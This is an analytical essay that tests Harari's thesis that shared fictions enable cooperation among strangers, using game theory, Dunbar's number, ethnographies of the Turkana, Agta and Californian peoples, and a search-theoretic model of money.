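# Harari's claim that shared fictions make large-scale cooperation possible, and what it implies for governing AI

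## Harari's argument and the problem it answers

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Sapiens*, Harari (2011) argued that humans came to dominate the planet because millions of strangers can work together, and that they can do so because they believe the same stories about gods, nations, money, laws and companies. He calls the things in these stories fictions. The book appeared first in Hebrew and three years later in English, and Harari has restated its argument many times since, lately in connection with artificial intelligence (AI).

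Harari's subject is large-scale cooperation, meaning joint action by so many people that most of them do not know one another. He uses the word "cooperation" neutrally, and in his 2015 TED talk *Why Humans Run the World* he counts prisons, slaughterhouses and concentration camps as systems of cooperation. Governments and companies that wanted to limit competition in AI would have to cooperate on this scale without a common government, religion or nation. It therefore matters what cooperation between strangers depends on, and whether it requires people to believe false things.

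### The argument step by step

The book and the talk together give an argument in five steps.

1. Humans dominate other animals because they cooperate both flexibly and in very large numbers, and no other animal does both. Alone on an island with a chimpanzee, Harari would bet on the chimpanzee. With a thousand of each he would bet on the humans, because a thousand chimpanzees cannot cooperate at all.
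2. Personal acquaintance holds together only small groups. Chimpanzee troops usually number twenty to fifty. Humans can also gossip about who is honest and who cheats, and this raises their limit to about 150, a figure Harari takes from sociological research.
3. Cities, churches, states and companies are far larger than that, so something other than acquaintance must hold them together. Harari's answer is a common story. Two Catholics who have never met can pay for a hospital together because both believe that God became man and died for their sins.
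4. The story need not be true. Gods, nations, money and human rights exist, for Harari, only in the common imagination of human beings, yet people who believe in them follow the same rules.
5. People can therefore reorganise their cooperation by changing the story, without waiting for their genes to change. In Harari's example the French went "almost overnight" in 1789 from believing in the divine right of kings to believing in the sovereignty of the people.

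The number of people who can all know one another is limited partly because the number of pairs in a group grows much faster than the group itself. Harari points out that a band of fifty people contains 1,225 pairs, and a gossip has to keep track of how each pair gets on. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs. The carmaker Peugeot, Harari's main example, has about 200,000 employees by his count, which makes some 20 billion pairs.

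Harari also uses Peugeot to show what he means by a fiction. A disaster could kill every employee and flatten every factory, and the company could still borrow money, hire new people and rebuild. If a judge dissolved the company, it would cease to exist even though its factories and workers remained. Armand Peugeot created it in 1896 by having a lawyer complete the steps French law required, after which millions of people behaved as if it existed. Harari compares the lawyer to a priest consecrating bread. He adds that an imagined reality is not a lie, since most of the people who sustain it sincerely believe in it.

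In *Nexus* (2024), Harari describes the third step in terms of networks. Neanderthals had only human-to-human chains, but *Homo sapiens* also acquired human-to-story chains, and any number of people can connect to the same story. He gives the Catholic Church and China about 1.4 billion members each, and the global trade network about 8 billion. *Nexus* also sets a looser limit on how many people can know one another, at "a few hundred". The larger change is that *Nexus* uses shared stories to explain not only how a weak ape came to rule the world, as *Sapiens* does, but also why it handles its power so badly. A story can be a cruel delusion and still bind a great many people just as well, and Harari names Nazism and Stalinism as two of the strongest networks humans have built. He also worries that AI systems can now write such stories themselves.

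The move from the second step to the third is the weakest. Acquaintance cannot hold 200,000 people together, but it does not follow that stories do. Written records, courts, wages and overlapping small groups could do so instead, and Harari has to show either that they fail or that they are themselves stories. He does the second, counting courts and wages as fictions. This keeps the argument intact but makes "story" a very broad term.

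### Three ways of existing

In a later chapter of *Sapiens*, Harari sorts phenomena into three classes. An objective phenomenon exists whatever anyone believes. Radioactive materials killed Marie Curie even though she did not know they could harm her. A subjective phenomenon, such as a child's imaginary friend, depends on one person's beliefs and vanishes when that person stops believing. An inter-subjective phenomenon exists in the linked beliefs of many people. It survives if one person stops believing but disappears if everyone does. Harari says that if Peugeot's chief executive alone stopped believing in Peugeot, he would land in a mental hospital and someone else would take over his office.

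Harari puts law, money, gods and nations in this third class, where the word "fiction" covers two kinds of belief. Someone who accepts a banknote believes that other people will accept it in turn, and that belief is true because so many people hold it. Harari (2015) writes in *Why humans run the world*, a written version of the talk, that while millions believe the story, the green piece of paper "really is worth five bananas". A person who expects God to reward good deeds after death is making a claim about the world, and if there is no God, that claim is false however many people share it. Both beliefs can help strangers cooperate, but only the religious one has to be mistaken to count as a fiction.

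Human rights fall somewhere in between. Harari argues that equality and rights have no basis in biology. He imagines a reader replying that people know this, and support equality because believing in it makes society stable and prosperous. Harari agrees, and writes that this is exactly what he means by an imagined order. A few paragraphs later, though, he argues that such an order survives only if large parts of the population, and especially of the elite and the security forces, truly believe in it, and that its upholders must never admit it is imagined. These two passages are in tension. If the knowing reader's support is enough, a society can rest on an agreement that everyone understands to be one, but if true believers are necessary, many people have to be wrong about what they are upholding.

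Harari argues that true believers are necessary because force alone is not enough. Soldiers and police can compel the population, but someone has to organise the soldiers, and Harari thinks violence is the hardest collective activity to organise. He concludes that at least some commanders and soldiers must believe in something, "be it God, honour, motherland, manhood or money". Including money weakens the argument, because a soldier who serves for pay needs to believe that he will be paid and that shops will accept the money, and both beliefs may be true.

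### Where irrationality comes in

In a July 2026 interview with El País, Harari was asked why humans are destroying their own home. He answered that humans are the most intelligent beings, "but also the most delusional" (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). His example was people in the region where he lives who believe that God will reward them for killing someone of another religion, which he said no animal would ever think. He treats delusion purely as a defect in that answer, but in the TED talk he presents the same readiness to believe as the secret of human success. He says no one could get a banana out of a chimpanzee by promising it endless bananas in chimpanzee heaven, whereas humans do believe such stories, "which is why we control the world".

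Together, the two remarks suggest that human irrationality made large-scale cooperation possible. This claim is much bolder than the one about Peugeot, and Harari's writings contain at least three claims of different strength.

The weak claim is that large-scale cooperation needs shared expectations about what other people will do. Harari told Edwards, who interviewed him for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that large networks rest on trust and that stories create trust between strangers. The first part of that statement is the weak claim, and the payoff tables below show why it is hard to deny.

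The middle claim is that shared stories about things such as gods, nations or rights have to carry those expectations. Harari commits himself to this when he writes that imagined orders are "the only way large numbers of humans can cooperate effectively". He went further in an email interview, Smithsonian magazine's *What Makes Humans Different?*, saying that it is impossible to maintain social order without some kind of religion. By religion he meant any system of norms founded on a belief in superhuman laws, such as communism or Nazism. One large body of strangers who cooperated steadily without any such story would refute the claim, unless "story" is defined so broadly that it covers whatever they had instead.

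The strong claim is that false or irrational beliefs support large-scale cooperation better than true ones. Harari comes closest to it in his recent work, though he had already argued for the advantages of fiction in 2019. He gives his reasons in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's interview about *Nexus*. Truth, he says, takes effort to establish, because finding out why Rome fell requires years of learning Latin and reading inscriptions, while anyone can make up a story about it in a minute. Truth is also complicated, while a story can be as simple as its teller likes. Finally, truth is often painful, and a politician who told voters all of it would lose.

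These are good reasons to expect that fictions will spread more easily than truths, but they do not show that people who share a fiction keep their commitments to one another better than people who share a truth. Spread does matter, since a population cannot coordinate around a story that most of its members have never heard. But a rule like driving on the left is also easy to come up with, simple and painless, and nobody has to be deceived to follow it.

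Harari himself qualifies the strong claim. A country that ignores physics will build a bomb that does not explode. But its physicists also need millions of miners, engineers, builders and farmers, and in the myth that motivates these workers "the facts are not so crucial". On this view, a society needs some truth and some order, and order usually matters more. Whether that order has to come from a falsehood is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing what makes cooperation between strangers difficult.

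### Two problems that strangers face

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Suppose two traders in distant towns have agreed to exchange goods. Each can send the promised goods (cooperate) or rubbish (defect). The first number in each cell is what trader A gets, and the second is what trader B gets.

| Cooperation problem | B cooperates | B defects |
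|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by cheating whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 4 if B sends good wares and 2 instead of 0 if B sends rubbish. B is in the same position, so two traders who reason correctly end with 2 each when they could have had 4 each by being honest. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cheating is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither trader can do better by changing their own choice alone. Trust does not help, because the more certain A is that B will be honest, the more certain A is of getting 5 by cheating.

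The other difficulty appears in a hunt that Harari describes, in which dozens of people surround a herd of wild horses and drive it into a gorge. In a version with only two hunters, they share the horses if both hold their places. A hunter who leaves to chase hares gets less than a share of the horses, though the catch is a little bigger if the other hunter isn't chasing hares too. A hunter left alone with the herd gets nothing.

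| Coordination problem | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only payoff that has changed is the lone defector's, which is now 3 instead of 5. Each hunter now wants to hold his place if the other will. There are two stable equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, and which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. Cooperating is worth 4*p* to A on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *p* is 2/3 or more. If two hunters know nothing about each other and each puts the probability at 1/2, both will go after hares, because that is worth 2.5 to each and holding the line is worth only 2, although both would have preferred the horses.

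The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose the drive fails if even one of a hundred other hunters leaves his place, and each decides independently. A should then stay only if the chance that all hundred will stay is at least 2/3, which requires each of them to be about 99.6 per cent reliable. Most real undertakings can spare a few people, but the example shows why a large group needs far firmer expectations than a pair does, which is the weak claim in its simplest form.

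### Why gossip works in a village and fails in an empire

The traders' position looks hopeless only because they deal once. If they deal repeatedly, a trader who is honest today can expect honesty from others later. Suppose everyone follows one rule: cooperate with anyone not known as a cheat, and never again with anyone who is. A trader who cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, a gain of 1. Among strangers, the cheat's next partner will be someone other than the victim, and may not have heard about the cheating. Let *q* be the probability that a cheat is found out, meaning that the next partner has heard. A cheat who is found out gets 2 in every later round, while an honest trader gets 4, so the cheat loses 2 per round from then on.

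How heavily that loss counts depends on the weight of the next round, *w*, which lies between 0 and 1. It is low for people who are impatient, or who may not be trading much longer. A loss of 2 in the next round weighs 2*w* today, in the one after it 2*w*², and so on, which adds up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*). The cheat suffers it with probability *q*. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain of 1:

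2*qw*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, which rearranges to *w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

If every cheat is found out, *w* only has to be at least 1/3. If one cheat in ten is found out, *w* has to be at least 0.83. If *w* is simply the chance of another round, dealings must last an average of 1.5 rounds in the first case and 6 in the second. If one cheat in a hundred is found out, they must last an average of 51 rounds.

Harari gives gossip this role, saying that it protects a group from cheats and freeloaders. In a band of fifty, everybody hears of a swindle by evening, so *q* is close to 1. In a city, the swindler can move to a street where nobody has heard about it. Cooperation with strangers is hard because *q* falls, and *w* often falls too, since people passing through have less to lose from a bad reputation. The formula gives no sharp threshold in group size, at 150 or anywhere else. Cooperation gets gradually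 harder as news spreads less well, and anything that helps news spread allows larger groups to cooperate.

Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If all the traders expect each other to cheat, cheating is still the best choice, however long the dealings last. Suppose *w* is one half and cheating is always discovered. Over the whole series, a trader who follows the rule gets 8 against another who follows it and 2 against one who always cheats. A trader who always cheats gets 7 against one who follows the rule and 4 against another constant cheat. Following the rule is therefore better when the partner is more than 2/3 likely to follow it. Repetition leaves the traders with the same problem as the hunters, which is to settle what to expect of each other.

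### What a story could change in these sums

A story can change the payoffs. Suppose A believes that a god takes 2 from anyone who cheats an honest partner. A then expects a lone defector to get 3 instead of 5, and if B shares the belief, the first table becomes the second. The god need not exist, because A acts on the payoffs that A believes in. A false belief can therefore deter cheating, which explains Harari's claim that a single priest often does the work of a hundred soldiers, far more cheaply. A court that fines cheats 2 changes the table in the same way. The court has to pay its judges and bailiffs, but its fine also deters nonbelievers.

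Law can alter payoffs in other ways too. Harari describes a wagon-maker in thirteenth-century France who could lose his house, his cow and his liberty if his business failed, and so might well have decided not to open one. The limited liability company removed most of that risk by changing the rules on who owes what, so strangers could invest in a common venture without staking everything they owned. An investor who understood that the company was a legal invention had the same protection as one who had never thought about it.

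A story can also change how likely people think detection is. Someone who believes in an all-seeing god takes *q* to be 1 whatever the neighbours know, and the weight the next round must have drops from 0.83 to 1/3. Account books and inspectors can also raise *q*, even for unbelievers. Shared rules help by settling what counts as cheating. If two towns disagree about what a fair measure of grain is, honest traders from one will get a reputation as swindlers in the other, and the wrong people will be punished.

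Stories can also change expectations, which determine whether the hunters cooperate and, once dealings repeat, whether the traders do too. A story about what members of a nation or a church do for one another can lift *p* above 2/3. Nobody has to believe anything false, because if enough people expect the others to hold their places, they hold their own, and the expectation turns out to be correct. The expectation is also inter-subjective in Harari's sense, since it survives one person's doubt but collapses when doubt is widespread.

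It is not quite enough, though, for everyone to know the story. Harari writes in *Nexus* that people no longer had to know each other and "just had to know the same story". Suppose a messenger goes round the hunters' camps at night to tell them that the drive begins at dawn, and has a 60 per cent chance of reaching any given hunter. Hunter A has heard, but B will come only if he has heard too, so A can put the chance of B coming at no more than 0.6. That is below the 2/3 he needs, so A stays at home. If B has heard, he reasons the same way. The hunt therefore fails even in the 36 per cent of cases where both know the plan, although both want the horses.

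The hunters lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. Announcing the plan at a fire where they are all sitting creates common knowledge at once, because each hunter hears the plan and sees the others hear it. Public oaths, coronations and services where a whole congregation recites the same creed can do the same for much larger groups. Common knowledge would also explain why the change in Harari's French example happened so quickly. Many people can privately doubt a king for years but keep obeying him because each expects the others to obey. After a public act of defiance that everyone knows everyone has seen, they can all stop obeying at the same time.

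## Cooperation in societies without states

Harari applies his argument to people who had no state, money or scripture. In *Sapiens*, he writes that foragers had no instinct for working with strangers, but that hundreds of them could cooperate "thanks to their shared myths". He says stories of ancestral spirits and totems could bring together up to about 500 people to trade seashells, hold a festival or wipe out a band of Neanderthals. Foragers and herders make a good test of his argument because they lack courts, police and most of the other things that might hold a large group together.

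### Is there a limit at 150?

Harari's figure for the largest group that gossip can hold together comes from the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 Dunbar compared primate species and found that those with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tended to live in larger groups. The proposed explanation is that keeping track of relationships takes brain capacity. Dunbar fitted a line to these species and extended it to the human brain, which gave a group size of 148, usually rounded to 150. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses the number, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 230, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

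In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the analysis with newer and larger datasets, using two statistical methods that both account for the resemblance between closely related species.

| Basis of the estimate | Species | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Least-squares estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, allowing for the rest of the brain | 71 | 69.2 (3.8–292.0) | 16.4 (2.1–127.7) |
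| Ratio of neocortex to the rest of the brain | 71 | 108.6 (4.6–520.0) | 42.0 (5.2–336.3) |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 142 | 79.8 (4.1–329.9) | 23.6 (3.2–175.6) |
| Brain volume, allowing for body weight | 126 | 79.1 (4.0–335.4) | 23.8 (3.2–177.8) |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the Bayesian estimate in the top row the best test of Dunbar's idea. It puts the average human group at 69 people, but anything from 4 to 292 would fit the data. One of their supplementary analyses gave 134, close to Dunbar's figure, with an interval from 7 to 583. The intervals are wide partly because the human brain lies far outside the range of the other species, so a small change in the slope of the line makes a large difference to the estimate for humans. All these figures are averages, so a ceiling on group size would have to lie near the top of the interval, which is above 150 in seven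 of the eight cases.

Defenders of the number have other evidence. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* brings together counts of people's contacts from Christmas card lists, wedding invitations, phone records and email, which average about 154. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* still gives about 150 as the natural size of a human group. The counts suggest that one person keeps up with a hundred or two hundred others, but they are weak evidence of how many people can cooperate, because no two people have quite the same acquaintances. Foragers live in households, clusters of households and camps, and *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes how families link the camps by moving between them. News of a cheat can travel along those links well beyond the cheat's own circle. As in the repeated game, there is no particular group size at which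 gossip stops working and a shared myth becomes necessary.

### Cattle raids among the Turkana

The Turkana are a people of about a million in northern Kenya, many of them nomadic herders. They have no central authority that could order anyone to fight, but a few hundred men sometimes gather to seize cattle from a neighbouring people. The anthropologist Sarah Mathew did nine and a half months of fieldwork there between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she recruited herders in a town near the ethnic border because the risk of raids in the surrounding settlements was too high.

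*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) draws on a representative sample of 88 recent raids. The raiding parties numbered several hundred warriors, who were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each man faced about a 1 per cent risk of death, while the benefits went to the group. This is a cooperation problem because each man would be safer hanging back, and his absence would hardly change the outcome of a fight between hundreds.

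Some men did hang back or desert. The community criticises such men, and their age-mates may beat and fine them. Age-mates are men born within the same four to seven years, who keep company while herding, at gatherings and on raids. So a raiding party of strangers contains smaller groups of men who know each other well. A warrior does not have to know the other three hundred, as long as his own age-mates are watching him and he expects other men's age-mates to be watching them. In terms of the repeated game, the chance of discovery stays high even in a large party.

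The motive for punishing is less obvious. Boyd and Richerson (2022), in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, imagine a battle with 300 people on one side. Whoever confronts a coward bears the whole burden, while all 300 share the benefit. Someone who leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free-rider, and if everyone does this, cowards go unpunished.

For *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (2017), Mathew told Turkana adults stories about an invented warrior who sees another man behave like a coward. In some versions the warrior punished the coward properly, and in others he did nothing, punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. Mathew then asked the listeners whether the warrior had done wrong, and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him. They disapproved much more of the warrior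 who did nothing than of the one who punished properly, and even more of excessive or mistaken punishment. They were also more likely to condemn a man who punished without consulting others, or who did not belong to the group responsible for punishing the coward.

A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that hanging back is worth 10 to a coward. A beating and a fine that leave him 12 worse off will make him fight. The effort and ill feeling involved in punishing him would leave a lone punisher 6 worse off, which is more than he would gain from one braver man among three hundred. If twenty age-mates do it together, each loses only 0.3, and very mild disapproval of shirkers is enough to outweigh that. Mathew makes a similar point to explain why she found no report of anyone punishing a man for failing to punish. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of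 answers to hypothetical questions.

Laboratory experiments on punishment give more mixed results. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, note that its effects vary with the setting, that most studies reporting a benefit prevent the targets from retaliating, and that studies with positive results may be more likely to be published. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when they paid outsiders to punish, the people punished contributed less to others afterwards. They argue that payment makes a punisher's motives harder to trust. Turkana norms partly guard against retaliation and distrust, because people condemn retaliation for a deserved beating and expect punishers to agree among themselves first. Religion, loot or glory may also draw men to raids, but the raids still show that several hundred near-strangers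 can risk their lives together under rules that their peers enforce.

### Foragers who cooperated by the hundred

Boyd and Richerson use evidence from several continents to argue that foragers, and not just herders like the Turkana, cooperated in large groups. They dispute the view of many scholars that foragers rarely cooperated in groups larger than a band of 20 or 30. In 1771 a European traveller near the Coppermine River in Arctic Canada saw between 350 and 600 people using a driveline, a long funnel of stone cairns that guides migrating caribou towards hunters. In Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago, and archaeologists estimate from the amount of meat that 150 people took part. The Yurok of California built a weir across the Klamath River every spring to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber, and about 70 put up the weir. Early in the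 nineteenth century an Iñupiaq war party of 350 to 400 men attacked an Alaskan village of about 600 people.

Some of the archaeological estimates are uncertain. The estimate that an average of 143 people built each of a set of pronghorn corrals in Nevada assumes that hunters finished each corral in one twelve-hour day. If they took three days, about 48 people would have been enough. Boyd and Richerson also say that they looked where they expected to find large groups. In Africa, where modern humans probably evolved, nobody has observed large communal hunts or warfare among the Ju/'hoansi or the Hadza, the best-known foragers of open country. The largest net hunts in the Congo Basin involve sixty-odd people, all from one band. The review therefore shows that foragers could cooperate in groups of hundreds, and that some depended on this for food and winter clothing, but not that all of them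 did.

It is also unclear how many participants were strangers. People from neighbouring bands who met every autumn would probably have known many of the others. Some of these projects are also closer to coordination problems than a cattle raid is. A fish trap with a gap in its wall lets fish escape at low tide, so everyone who has carried stones has a reason to see it finished.

Keeping the peace between separate peoples is harder, because they have no common authority. Boyd and Richerson describe how the Yurok, Hupa and Karok of northern California managed it with a shared set of rules. Every right and claim belonged to an individual, never to a family or village. Nobody could legitimately punish anyone else, and doing so was itself an offence. Every injury, even an insult, had a value in goods. Someone with a grievance shunned the offender. This was awkward for the friends and relatives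 of both, so they pressed the two to settle with the help of a mediator who knew the law. Once the goods had changed hands, even showing a grudge counted as a new offence.

Other peoples in the region handled quarrels between communities similarly. Warriors knew that their side would eventually have to pay for the people they killed, so even the winners had a reason to stop early. These rules forbid the punishment that the Turkana rely on. They also work without anyone holding a false belief. A man who paid for an insult needed to know that the other party would accept the goods and that their neighbours would hold both of them to the settlement.

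### When the "cognitive revolution" happened

Harari traces large-scale cooperation to a "cognitive revolution" about 70,000 years ago, when humans acquired "fictive" language and could share imagined realities. Communal hunting seems to be much older. At Gran Dolina cave in Spain, butchered bison bones from about 400,000 years ago come from at least two mass kills, probably by the earlier human species *Homo heidelbergensis*. *Cooperation in the Paleolithic* (2026), an essay on a personal website, cites work by Morin and colleagues that puts the earliest evidence of communal hunting at 780,000 years ago or more. At Salzgitter-Lebenstedt in Germany, Neanderthals appear to have driven reindeer into a narrowing valley about 54,000 years ago, much as hunters in North America later trapped bison.

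Archaeologists can't tell from the bones how many people took part in a hunt. Two archaeologists whom Boyd and Richerson cite think that the drive in Germany would have required "every member of the society", but that could still be fewer than 150 people. The African evidence is weaker. Antelope bones at Bovid Hill in Kenya could be from 35,000 to 100,000 years old. They may come from one large hunt, but they may also have piled up over a long period.

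The best evidence for Harari's date of 70,000 years ago is the rapid spread of modern humans out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Since people everywhere can cooperate on a large scale, they probably had the ability before they dispersed. But the migration shows only the latest date by which the ability had appeared, and it may have appeared much earlier. The trade networks that carried shells and toolmaking stone across Ice Age Europe date from later, about 30,000 to 21,000 years ago. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that wide home ranges, mobility and reliance on culture developed gradually from around two million years ago. A sudden change 70,000 years ago remains possible, but these finds can be explained without one.

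The Neanderthal hunts are a bigger problem for Harari, who attributes shared stories only to *Homo sapiens*. If a hunting drive did require everyone in a Neanderthal society, either Neanderthals also had shared stories or cooperation on that scale does not depend on such stories.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan raises a different objection in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). Harari writes that many animals, including all apes and monkeys, have vocal languages, so on his account fiction is what sets human language apart. Narayanan, who spent ten years studying marmoset calls, replies that no other animal has a language, if language means a rule-bound system of symbols. Language lets people plan a hunt, report a coward and agree on a fine, as well as tell myths. If chimpanzees have no language, comparing them with humans cannot show that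 myths, rather than these other uses of language, made large-scale cooperation possible.

### Storytellers among the Agta

In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) looked directly for an effect of stories among the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering on the Philippine island of Luzon. Over three nights, three elders told the researchers four stories of the kind the Agta tell to children and to each other. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, find that they are equally strong and agree to take a shift each. In another, a monkey leads his friends in tricking a giant into a cave full of bees and ants. The friends then congratulate the monkey and remind him that an eagle could still eat him.

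Smith and colleagues collected 89 stories from seven forager societies, and about 70 per cent dealt with how people should behave towards one another. A story about the sun and moon teaches equality between the sexes, and one about a monkey teaches both cooperation and modesty in leaders. Traditional Agta belief includes no god who punishes wrongdoing. The researchers suggest that stories help people coordinate by making the rules close to common knowledge.

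To measure storytelling, the team asked 297 people in 18 camps to name any number of their camp's best storytellers. They calculated the share of camp members who named each person, then averaged these shares to give the camp a score. Scores ranged from 3 to 21 per cent. Then 290 adults played a game in private. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal, and the player could keep it or give it to anyone pictured. On average, players kept 62.6 per cent of their tokens.

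Players gave away more rice in camps with higher storytelling scores. After allowing for camp size, kinship and district, each extra percentage point in the score was associated with about 2.2 percentage points more rice given away. The estimated difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring camps was 39 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9 to 69). Good storytellers also had roughly double the odds of being chosen as a future camp-mate, a bigger advantage than good fishers had. They had on average half a child more than other people.

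There were 290 players, but each camp has a single storytelling score, so the comparison rests on only 18 camps. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, with close-knit camps telling more stories. In 11 camps they controlled for how often people spent time together, and the result held. The measure is also open to doubt. In some camps everyone named at least one storyteller, while in one camp 62.5 per cent of people named nobody. People who think well of their neighbours may name more of them and also give them more rice, even if the stories have no effect. An experiment that assigned people to hear a cooperative story or a neutral one would help, and Smith and colleagues propose something similar.

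The small size of the camps is a more serious limitation when applying the study to Harari's argument. The average Agta camp has 49 people and the largest 156, and players were giving rice to people they knew. The study supports the idea that stories strengthen cooperation among acquaintances, who can already rely on gossip, but it does not test cooperation between strangers. It also does not separate the effect of fiction from that of other stories, because Smith and colleagues include jokes and true anecdotes. They mention true stories the Ju/'hoansi tell about sharing and rule-breakers. A listener can also learn from the monkey's story without believing it happened.

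### What norms leave for stories to explain

People can learn norms without any story. *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2021) reports that Aka children in Central Africa say their parents will withhold food if they refuse to babysit.

Harari could answer that norms, like courts and wages, are fictions too. In *A Response to Yuval Harari's 'Sapiens'*, the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike (2017, quoted in New Politics) calls this use of the word "fiction" "a perverse way of stating the obvious fact" that laws and nations are not material. A law is real even though nobody can touch it, whereas Santa Claus is a fiction. The Turkana rule against cowardice is real too, and a cowardly warrior will be beaten even if he doubts that the rule exists. The Turkana confirm the middle claim only if "story" is broad enough to cover such rules.

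Punishment alone does not explain which rules a group adopts or whom those rules protect. Boyd and Richerson point out that a group can punish people for wearing the wrong clothes as easily as for cowardice, so something else must determine which rules it adopts. Stories like those of the Agta may well play a part. The Modoc, who lived on the border of California and Oregon, raided the Pit River tribes but never another Modoc village, and a shared idea of who counted as Modoc could help to explain why.

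Stories may also help end violence that nobody can punish. Harari uses the Waorani of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who have no army, police or prisons, to argue that violence has declined mainly because of states. Narayanan replies that the Waorani once had some of the world's highest murder rates but have lived in relative peace since the early 1970s, still without police. Her evidence for recent years is the impression of a volunteer who visited in 2015, and she does not explain what ended the killing, which could as easily have been a new belief as a new rule.

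Peer enforcement is hardest to extend to people who are only passing through. In northern California a visiting trader was fairly safe, because robbing him created a grievance that somebody would have to pay for. Even so, traders usually travelled no more than a few kilometres, and valuable goods crossed the region by passing from one neighbour to the next. Shell beads, which people there used as money, travelled this way from the Pacific coast over the Sierra Nevada without anyone having to trust a stranger.

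## Money and whether it depends on a false belief

The people of northern California used shell beads as money without a government to issue them. Harari regards money as the most widely accepted fiction, since people who share neither a god nor a ruler will still accept the same coins and notes. If large-scale cooperation depends on false beliefs, money ought to depend on one too. A banknote is nearly useless in itself, so someone who works all month for banknotes may seem to hold a false belief about them.

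### Why anyone accepts a worthless token

Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, explained why such a person may be sensible. They started from the difficulty of barter. A baker who wants an economics lecture has to find a lecturer who wants bread.

In their model, a very large number of traders meet in random pairs. Each produces one kind of good, never wants his own, and likes a fraction *x* of the goods others make. Some traders start with a token instead of a good. Nobody can carry more than one item, and a trader with a token cannot produce until he spends it. The traders don't know each other's past dealings, and in the simplest version production costs nothing.

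Suppose that *x* is 1/10 and half the traders hold tokens. A trader with a good meets another trader with a good half the time, and in one in 100 of those meetings each wants what the other has, so he barters once in 200 meetings on average. A trader with a token only has to like what the other person has, provided that person accepts tokens. If everyone does, he buys something once in 20 meetings on average. If others accept tokens with probability *a*, his chance of buying in any meeting is *a*/20, which equals the 1/200 chance of barter when *a* is 1/10. So a token seems worth having if *a* is greater than *x*, that is, if people accept tokens more often than they accept goods in barter.

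This comparison leaves out the fact that a trader with a good can also sell it for a token later. To include that, let *T* be the value of holding a token and *G* the value of holding a good, each counting everything the trader can expect to consume from then on. Let *u* be the enjoyment he gets from a good he likes, *r* the rate at which he discounts the future, and *b* the probability that he himself accepts a token. Then:

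*rT* = ½*xa*(*u* + *G* − *T*)

*rG* = ½*x*²*u* + ½*xb*(*T* − *G*)

The first line covers a trader with a token. Half the time he meets someone with a good, he likes it with probability *x*, and its owner accepts the token with probability *a*. He then enjoys the good and goes back to being a producer. The second line covers a trader with a good, who may barter it or sell it for a token. Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives:

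(*T* − *G*)(*r* + ½*xa* + ½*xb*) = ½*xu*(*a* − *x*)

Everything here except *T* − *G* and *a* − *x* is positive, so a token is worth more than a good exactly when *a* is greater than *x*.

The model has three equilibria. If nobody accepts tokens, *a* is 0, and a trader who took one could never spend it, so everyone is right to refuse. If everybody accepts them, *a* is 1, and everyone gains by accepting. If *a* equals *x*, traders do equally well by accepting or refusing, so they might all accept one token in ten. This last equilibrium is unstable, because if slightly more people accept tokens, everyone will want to accept them, and if slightly fewer do, everyone will want to refuse.

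In each case the traders' belief about one another is true. The University of Helsinki's lecture notes on the model, *Monetary theory* (2015), describe the belief that nobody takes money as "vindicated", since everyone who holds it refuses money. In a market where everyone accepts tokens, a sceptic who refuses them because they are only paper is the one with a false belief.

A true belief of this kind can still leave people worse off. If traders each like a tenth of all goods (*x* = 1/10), they consume an average of one good per hundred meetings without tokens and 2.75 with them. But if they each like half of all goods, they consume 25 goods per hundred meetings without tokens and only about 19 with them, because half the traders are holding tokens when they could be producing. Each trader would still be right to expect the others to accept tokens, and right to accept them himself.

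Belief cannot turn just anything into money, either. When production takes effort, sellers accept tokens only if they can expect to spend them reasonably soon. In *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, a primer by Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, money fails to circulate if production takes too much effort, if traders are too impatient or if there are too many tokens. In Kiyotaki's *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange*, people also refuse an object that is especially burdensome to hold.

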